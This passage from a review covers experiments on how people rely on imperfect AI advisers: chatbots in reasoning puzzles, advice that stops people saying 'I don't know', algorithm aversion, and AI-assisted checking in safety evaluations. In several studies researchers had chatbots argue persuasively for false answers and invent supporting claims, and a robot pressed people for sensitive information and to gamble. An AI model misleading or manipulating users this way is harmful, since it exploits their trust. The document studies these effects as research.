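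On average, people chose reminders even when they would have earned more by relying on memory. Those who underestimated their memory tended to make this choice more often. A low error rate in the aid cannot prevent this excessive asking, because people are misjudging their own unaided accuracy rather than the aid's.

### A chatbot that is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which people could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. Including an additional online sample, 1,372 people took part. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

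In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

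People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, whether or not they asked for it. These figures average about 51%, so having a chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped slightly. This is plausible because people working alone were also wrong more than half the time. If people kept asking for and following its answers at the same rates, having the chatbot would raise accuracy at any error rate below about 64%.

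Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In their combined analysis of all the experiments, they apply it whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. People did this in 73.2% of the cases where they received a wrong answer. In 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle correctly, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

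The 73.2% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. The experiments did not use the two-step design, so nobody knows what each person would have answered alone, but the overall results from the first experiment allow a rough estimate. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people saw them on 52.8% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't ask, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who did. They followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, so in about two-thirds of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway.

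Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased, but people in this experiment were not told which answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more asked more often and followed more of the wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of them.

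#### Time pressure

In the second experiment, 485 people could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without a chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without it, perhaps because asking also takes time.

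Time pressure also did not clearly change how well people told right advice from wrong. Under time pressure, they followed 67.4% of the right answers and 72.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 80.3% and 74.6% without it. The drop for right answers may be partly due to people running out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

Under time pressure, people who asked the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, or about 42% on average, compared with 34.0% for people who asked once or never. But people chose how often to ask, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

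#### Payment and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people could become more selective. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither payment for right answers nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
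| Right advice followed after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed after asking | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Average accuracy with the chatbot available | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Payment and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 to 35 percentage points. A general loss of trust can't explain all of this improvement, because people followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

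Having the chatbot available raised average accuracy by about seven percentage points when people received no payment or feedback, but made little difference when they received both. With payment and feedback, people were right 64% of the time on their own, while the chatbot was right half the time, so they had less to gain from asking and more to lose from following a wrong answer. The comparison is approximate because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

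Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their results do not separate the effect of trying harder from the effect of learning how often the chatbot was wrong. The puzzles also make wrong advice unusually tempting. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were a clean demonstration of the phenomenon but not a complete account of how people use AI.

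### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In the puzzle experiments, people had to choose between their own answer and the chatbot's, but in many real situations they could also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know.

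The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study almost always got wrong. People could ask for its advice in four of the experiments, while in the fifth the advice appeared automatically. In some conditions, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer.

The table compares the two experiments that were most alike apart from how people received the advice. "Declined" means people said they didn't know, left the answer blank or typed something meaningless.

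| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice displayed, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice displayed, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Whether people requested the advice or received it automatically seems to have made little difference, partly because most people asked whenever they could. Those who could request advice did so on an average of 5.27 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.53 when it was. The results for automatic advice come from a separate experiment, so small differences between the two sets of results could be due to who took part.

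The money gave people a reason to be careful, and they asked less, declined more and got more answers right. But its effect was small compared with the AI's. With advice on request, people would have lost an average of about three cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken money's effect on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

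Only one of the experiments measured confidence. When no money was at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. When money was at stake, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, nearly twice as high. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller increase, while its discussion gives the larger one.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants received no feedback and had no way of knowing this. Someone who believes an adviser is right more than half the time should answer instead of declining, even with money at stake. That belief was plausible, since the researchers report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

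The fall in right answers is harder to defend. Across the experiments that measured this, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it when no money was at stake. The AI therefore replaced answers that people would have got right alone, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right and doing so would often improve their results.

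### Reluctance to ask

People in these experiments readily asked a machine for help, which took a click or a few words. Asking another person can be harder. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) watched 20 people build a 32-piece model with a robot arm that fetched some of the pieces. The researchers had hidden the 23rd piece in a cardboard box and removed the color from the instructions so that everyone would get stuck at least once. Participants could say "need help" to speak to a human assistant outside the room.

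People took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after they seemed to realise they needed it. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. This delay made up about 12% of the total task time. During the harder moments, 70% of people showed clear signs of frustration or stress, such as touching their face or panting. Two people did not finish the model, and another two finished it without the missing piece.

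Some delay before asking makes sense, because a person who keeps looking may find the piece without help. But someone who looks for two minutes and then asks anyway has spent time on both searching and asking. The simple model in the theory section leaves out this delay because it assumes that a person decides at the outset whether to search or ask.

In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 20 participants were open to help from a robot, and six were open to help from a person. Some said they would ask a robot sooner and more often. Participants also mentioned fears of bothering someone or being judged. The study had no comparison group with a machine assistant, so these answers are predictions about a robot assistant that nobody had used in the study. The human assistant could not see the workspace, which may have made asking for help seem less useful.

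A robot that gives useful hints may also influence people's other decisions. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (2018), Aroyo and colleagues had people hunt for hidden objects in a room with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that could help them. The robot also asked personal questions and later encouraged people to gamble their winnings. They report that people tended to build trust in the robot, reveal sensitive information, follow its suggestions and gamble. Good hints are evidence that the robot knows where the objects are, but little evidence that its advice to gamble is wise.

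### Chatbot or web search

For factual questions, people can often search the web instead of asking a chatbot, which takes more effort but usually offers several sources. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues randomly assigned people to research products with either a traditional search engine or a tool based on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

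People with the language model varied less in speed but more in accuracy. They tended to be fast and accurate, but the great majority of those who made an error did so on one item designed to be difficult. In a later summary, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that people tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks. Average accuracy over mostly easy questions can therefore be high even if people do badly when the adviser is wrong.

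Two later studies let people combine both sources. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, recorded the screens of 22 people as they researched four health questions and explained what they were doing. The screen had a web search on one half and a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, now an old model, on the other. People gave a yes-or-no answer before and after searching and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

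| Question | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help with female infertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help with low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

People's confidence rose on every question, including the two on which searching made them less accurate. The correct answer to both was that the treatment doesn't help.

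People who used only web search were right in 77% of cases, those who used only the chatbot in 76%, and those who used both in 47%. People tended to use both on the questions they found hardest, so the lower figure does not mean that combining the sources was harmful. On the two hard questions, the published figures indicate that people who used only web search were right in five or six of 11 cases, those who used only the chatbot in at most one of four, and those who used both in five or six of 29. Web search alone had the best record on these questions, but the numbers are small and people chose their own method.

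Mayerhofer and colleagues found signs that people checked the chatbot's answer, such as judging a source or comparing several, in only one of the 17 cases where someone used the chatbot alone. The chatbot gave no sources by default, and only one participant asked it for studies to support an answer. Eight people switched from web search to the chatbot because they were unhappy with their results, while nobody clearly switched the other way for that reason. Those who went back to web search did so to check the chatbot.

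However, people who checked in at least one of these ways were no more likely to be right (r = .03). The most common check was to judge whether a source looked trustworthy, which takes little effort and doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. People may also have checked more when questions were difficult, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

Yazan and colleagues measured how people checked a chatbot's answers in a larger sample by recording which web pages they opened. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with the chatbot's answer, which was wrong on three of them. People could send the chatbot further messages, press a button for a web search or use any other source.

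Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened a non-AI source on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at non-AI sources, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference. People checked somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

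As the models in the theory section show, always checking and never checking can each be reasonable for someone who cannot tell good answers from bad ones at a glance. But all participants faced the same 50% error rate, so many must have misjudged how much checking was worth. The setting may also have encouraged checking, because participants saw a search button beside every question and had installed a program that recorded their browsing.

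Visits to other AI sources were associated with higher accuracy, but visits to ordinary web pages were not. This pattern may be specific to the questions, because the researchers picked ones on which web sources conflict or are easy to misread, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a type of mosquito.

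Roughly half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm style that included emojis and praise for their questions. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with the neutral chatbot did (p = .030), which Yazan and colleagues present as an increase in over-reliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people follow the chatbot more often overall, with no sign that it changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

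## Experiments that vary how often an AI adviser is right

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far kept the error rate at one level, often 50%, so they show how people treat a fairly inaccurate adviser but not whether people would treat a more accurate one differently. To do so, people would first have to learn how accurate the adviser is, either from a description or by seeing whether its answers are right. Two well-known sets of experiments seemed to disagree about how people judge algorithms.

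### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. Their task was to predict past students' percentile rank among their classmates, and they were told that analysts had built a sophisticated model to do the same. Three groups then saw 15 forecasts, each followed by the true answer, from the model, from themselves or from both. A fourth group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus over ten more rounds.

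The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's but still inaccurate. About 18% of the model's forecasts and about 14% of people's were within five percentiles of the truth, which was close enough to earn a dollar. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This happened in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of these, people ranked US states by airline traffic, and their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

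Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. It may have been reasonable for people who saw only the model's forecasts, because they learned how large its errors were but not how large their own would be. It is harder to defend for people who saw both, since 83% of them across the five studies saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had seen none of its forecasts, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies where it could be tested.

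Errors also lowered confidence in the model more than confidence in the person. In the first study, people who saw no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for people who saw only the model's forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who saw no forecasts and 2.47 among those who saw only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The simple learning rule from the section on alarms predicts a larger drop for the forecaster people expected more from. It doesn't explain why most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

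Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the other direction. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The true weight was 164 pounds. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

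weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move to 152 in the first case and to 149 in the second. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the ranking of pop songs and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive.

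The two findings are compatible, because the people in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups had not seen mistakes either, and also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors. The two teams also made different comparisons. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants chose between an algorithm and their own judgement, which people tend to favour over anyone's advice. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between it and their own judgement.

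The labels "appreciation" and "aversion" don't indicate whether people rely on an algorithm as much as they should. A weight of 0.45 counts as appreciation only because the other group's weight was 0.30. The advice was really the average of 415 people's guesses and almost exactly right, so both groups gave it too little weight. Aversion also depends on how researchers set up the choice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

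### Learning a chatbot's accuracy from five conversations

Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people saw a model's errors, but not how many it made. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate. They cite earlier evidence that people rely more on systems that researchers describe as more accurate (Yin and colleagues, 2019) and on systems they have seen perform more accurately (Yu and colleagues, 2016). The advice in those earlier studies was brief and fixed in form. A chatbot can argue for its answer, which might help people judge the answer or might mislead them.

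In each of the four experiments, people first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. Each question had two possible answers, and people got about half the questions right. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

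The first four conversations, the introductory trials, established the chatbot's track record. A "helpful" chatbot argued for the right answer in all four, a "mixed" one in two and an "unhelpful" one in none. The fifth conversation, the final trial, tested what people had learned. The chatbot argued against the person's first answer, whatever its record, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

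The introductory questions were ones that the person had answered confidently, half of them rightly and half wrongly. Every chatbot agreed with the person on two and disagreed on two, so people could not judge a chatbot by how often it agreed with them. This matters because agreement is one of the few clues available to someone who never learns the right answers. If a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-option question with probability

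*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

On questions with two possible answers, a person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser on 80% of questions, with one that is right half the time on 50%, and with one that is always wrong on 20%. But a person who is right only half the time will agree with every adviser on 50% of questions. People who know little about a subject therefore can't use agreement to tell which advisers know more.

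The table shows how often students switched to the chatbot's answer in the final trial. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the student had been least sure about, and the chatbot was right for about half of students. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot was always wrong.

| Final question | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
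|---|---|---|---|
| Least sure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Least sure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Most sure, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Most sure, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation, followed the helpful chatbot much more than the unhelpful one. The chatbot's record made no significant difference without feedback, even if it had been wrong four times in a row. The first two experiments ran at different times with 123 and 128 students, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to this result. The third avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not.

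#### What feedback changed

In the third experiment, feedback cut the share of students who believed the unhelpful chatbot's final false answer from 48% to 21%, but raised the share who believed the helpful chatbot's from 38% to 67%. Feedback did not make students more sceptical overall, since the average across the two chatbots was about 43% without it and 44% with it.

All of the switches in the third experiment count as over-reliance, but many of the students who followed the helpful chatbot had good reason to. Feedback had just shown them that two of four answers they felt sure of were wrong, and that the chatbot was right about all four. Across the study, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide on these questions. Given that feedback, the students' best policy was probably to trust the chatbot over their own judgement, but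 the experiment tested them on the one question the chatbot got wrong.

The 61% who followed the unhelpful chatbot in the first experiment had less justification. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the person can choose the opposite. The chatbot had been wrong in all four previous conversations, so students it contradicted should usually have kept their own answer. These students knew the chatbot was poor, since they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one. But their average confidence on the final question was 21%, so they were close to guessing and may have found a fluent argument more convincing than a hunch.

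*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites Kahr and colleagues (2024) for the view that trust and reliance are not linearly related. The gap between these students' ratings and their behaviour is an example.

Even without feedback, students had some ability to spot false claims. When a chatbot disagreed with a student in the second experiment's introductory trials, the helpful chatbot changed the student's mind 83% of the time and the unhelpful one 53%. The difference was present from the first conversation, before either chatbot had a track record, so it probably came from the arguments themselves. Yet students who had rejected false arguments did not trust the chatbot less in the final trial. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the chatbot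 was unreliable.

The researchers pooled data from all four experiments to estimate how much being right helped a chatbot win an argument. Being right raised its success rate by about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and by about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People were therefore worst at telling good advice from bad when they were unsure, which is when they would be most likely to want advice.

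#### Hints without arguments

Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversations and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" (LLM stands for large language model) stating which answer was correct. In the final trial, students switched to the answer in the message 17% of the time, compared with 42% after a conversation.

The record of these bare hints also mattered. With feedback, students followed 25% of the final hints from a helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed 19% and 16%. Measured in odds, the effect of a good record did not differ significantly from its effect in conversations. Students may therefore have treated the chatbot's record like that of any other signal, rather than building a relationship with it. A good record did have a larger effect on the change in confidence in conversations, but the difference was only just significant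 (p = .049).

Conversation also let students test the chatbot's claims. In the introductory trials without feedback, when the chatbot disagreed with them, students switched 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With bare hints, they switched 25% of the time if it was right and 32% if it was wrong. So arguments made students more likely to accept false answers, but also gave them their only way to tell false answers from true ones.

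#### Human advisers

The fourth experiment recruited adults online and compared human advisers with a chatbot, this time based on GPT-5. The researchers gave the human advisers the same instructions as the chatbot and assigned them answers to defend. The 263 people receiving advice all got feedback, and in the introductory trials each adviser was either always right or right half the time. Over all five conversations, people's final answers matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

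In the final trial, people switched to the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This looks like algorithm appreciation, but its cause differs from that in Logg and colleagues' experiments, where the advice was identical and only the label differed. Here there was no label, and the advice itself differed. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with 5% of the chatbot's. One adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may give little weight to a right answer when the adviser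 supports it with a bad reason.

When the chatbot disagreed with people in their first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. After four right answers, it persuaded them 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and that errors reduce it, much as Dietvorst and colleagues found for statistical models. However, one exploratory comparison found that a perfect record increased the chatbot's influence from 74% to 90%. Unlike the main test, it compared trials in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right, so a good record may increase its influence more than the main test suggests.

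#### How far the results reach

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students, aged about 21 on average, at one American university. The online adults all had feedback, so nobody knows whether they would have done better without it. Neither group earned anything for right answers. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback together made people much more selective about a chatbot's advice.

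Five short conversations are also far fewer than people have over months of use. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own job will sometimes recognise an error or see a plan fail, and will agree with a good adviser more often than with a bad one. The experiments deliberately removed agreement as a clue to the adviser's quality. Assistants that are wrong every time are also unusual. In practice, assistants differ less in how often they are right, and people would need far more than four answers to detect the difference.

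The results may look slightly better than they should because the chatbot sometimes gave up its assigned answer during the conversation, almost always when that answer was false. It did so in 8.1% of the conversations in the third experiment, mostly in the final trial. Across the experiments, people who had disagreed with the chatbot switched to its assigned answer 71% of the time when it kept that answer and 8% of the time when it gave it up. A chatbot that always kept its assigned answer would probably have misled more students.

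### When help with checking makes people miss more errors

People find it hardest to get feedback when their job is to supply it, for example when they judge AI outputs so that developers can find and correct faults. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied 416 people doing such tasks. The 3,957 questions included whether a plan for a household robot was unsafe, whether an AI system was being deceptive and whether statements about different cultures were true. The AI models' error rates were about 35%, higher than they would be on easier material, because the researchers chose sets of questions that models often got wrong.

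Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Other groups of three answered with one of two kinds of help. In the first, the AI model Sonnet proposed up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, the model Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. People could change these answers.

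The researchers also had each model answer every question on its own. The table separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The figures for the questions it got right can be calculated from the published totals.

| | No help | List of answers (Sonnet) | No help | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Model right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
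| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains where Sonnet was right and the losses where it was wrong nearly cancelled out. For every 1,000 questions, people with the list of answers gained about 48 right answers and lost about 56. With the smaller questions, they gained about 73 and lost about 53.

The AI's help makes little difference on average, so this matters little if people's answers are the final product. But if people are there to catch the model's mistakes, only the bottom row matters, and there their success fell by roughly 40%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of questions. Someone who could always choose correctly between its answer and the unaided group's would be right on 78.0%, because the two often erred on different questions. Much of this advantage is lost when people repeat the model's errors. On the most detailed descriptions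 of unsafe robot plans, for example, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

Offering several answers did little to protect people from a wrong one. The list did not show which answer was the model's first choice. When that choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people picking from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time in the questions about deception, and 16% in a set about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Whatever led the model to the wrong answers may also have misled people. With the smaller questions, people often had little left to do. In the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the blanks.

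The error figures are based on the answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from what it proposed as an assistant, so they don't exactly count the bad advice that people accepted. For example, on some factual questions the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping. The groups also took part in separate studies, and it is unclear from the available records whether the researchers assigned people to them at random. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the differences as observational. But the same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, which used different models, so it is less likely that one unusual group of people produced it.

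Results also varied widely by subject. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but the list of answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any one task.

### Errors that fall in one place

The robot plans illustrate a more general problem with error rates. An adviser that is right most of the time may still fail on the cases that matter most, or on one type of case. Suppose 70 of 100 patients have a cold, 25 have influenza and five have dengue fever. A diagnostic tool gets 80 right, and all 20 of its errors are colds that it labels as dengue.

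The tool's overall error rate is 20%, but how far a user should rely on it depends on the diagnosis. Its cold and influenza diagnoses are always right, while only five of its 25 dengue diagnoses are. A user who knew this could accept the other 75 diagnoses and catch every error by checking the 25 dengue diagnoses more closely. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all three diagnoses, the user would have to check all 100 patients to be sure of catching them.

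A tool can develop this kind of fault through class imbalance, meaning that some outcomes are much rarer than others in its training data. For instance, a tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak may diagnose dengue too often. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people cope with such a tool. Forty-six people without medical training judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with advice. Each person used two versions of the tool, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases.

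With the balanced version, people got better over time at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, but the unbalanced version disrupted this learning. The researchers had suggested beforehand that people may find it harder to tell which of a tool's answers are correct when it keeps giving the same diagnosis.

Many people neglect base rates, giving too little weight to how common a disease is. Someone who assumes that all three diseases are equally common would expect about 33 dengue cases in 100 patients, so the 25 diagnoses in the example above would not seem suspicious. Von Felten and colleagues found that this neglect and the tool's bias reinforced each other, while balanced advice could help to correct the neglect.

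The study was small, and the symptoms came from an artificial data set. Unbalanced training data tends to make a model less accurate overall, so a comparison between two such models may partly reflect how many errors they make, as well as which cases they get wrong.

### Experts and lay people with the same adviser

How much people benefit from imperfect advice may also depend on their expertise, because experts should be better at spotting its mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student after a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise, meaning praise that is specific and credits the student's effort. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had agreed on the right answers.

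Everyone first completed a short training module. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with a label from GPT-4. Before or after these, they judged others for which the AI also explained its label. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of each 20 responses, including the first five, so that early errors would not put people off. The next table compares the sets without AI and with labels only. Its middle row follows from the other two.

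| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| AI right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |
| AI wrong | 48.4% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 24.5% |

Lay people followed 75.5% of the AI's wrong labels, compared with 66.0% for tutors, but they also followed more of its right ones. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, lay people gained more from it than tutors did. Both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

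Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer on those four responses as over-reliance. But without AI, tutors got 51.6% of them wrong and lay people 53.6%, so the AI's wrong labels probably changed only about 14% of the tutors' answers and 22% of the lay people's.

The tutors differed from lay people mainly in following the AI less often. They were only slightly better at telling when it was wrong. They followed correct labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for lay people. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than lay people.

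Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts for a living, including national security professionals, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but no better at resisting the chatbot's arguments. Willingness to think hard, measured by a questionnaire, predicted resistance better than expertise did.

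These results don't show that experts should always defer to the AI. If the tutors had been right 90% of the time on their own, overruling an adviser that was right 80% of the time would usually have been better, and lay people who followed it would have done worse than the tutors. The tutors were also younger than the lay people, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so age or experience with computers could explain part of the difference. Although the gap in following wrong labels was significant, the study found no clear evidence that AI help improved one group's overall accuracy more than the other's (p = .34).

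## Experiments that measure workload and checking effort

Busy people may follow an adviser because they have no time to check it. An adviser that is often wrong may also keep people busy, since someone has to find and repair its mistakes. At work both can happen at once, so if effort and reliance are linked, either could be causing the other. Researchers can separate these effects by varying a person's workload with the same adviser, or by varying the adviser on the same task.

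### Do busy people rely more?

Busy people often have good reason to rely more on a machine's advice. A second task takes attention away from the first, so people are less accurate on their own and find it harder to check the advice, while the machine usually works as well as before.

A heavier workload can make people rely more on an adviser even as they trust it less. Suppose someone who can concentrate is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and thinks an adviser is right on 75%. When the two disagree, this person should keep their own answer. Then a second task cuts their accuracy to 60%, and a few obvious mistakes by the adviser lower their estimate of its accuracy to 70%. They should now follow the adviser whenever the two disagree, although they trust it less.

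Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) studied trust and workload together in a simulated military command task. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, but this link was weaker when they had more to do. Busy people therefore seem to use automation partly because they need it, regardless of how much they trust it.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) gave younger and older adults two tasks at once and an aid that was right 70% of the time. Both groups performed worse when the workload was high. Younger adults also acted on more of the aid's warnings when they were busier, even when this hurt their results, while older adults followed the aid at a fairly high rate regardless of workload.

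Time pressure doesn't always have the same effect as extra work. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit did not make people consult the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers.

The evidence on robots is weaker. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people build a pyramid of ten blocks with a robot arm. (This is a different team from the one that proposed the decision-theoretic framework for reliance.) Participants placed their own blocks by steering the arm from a keyboard. They could take over before any of the robot's steps, but then lost any reward for that step. If the pyramid collapsed, they lost everything they had earned in that round.

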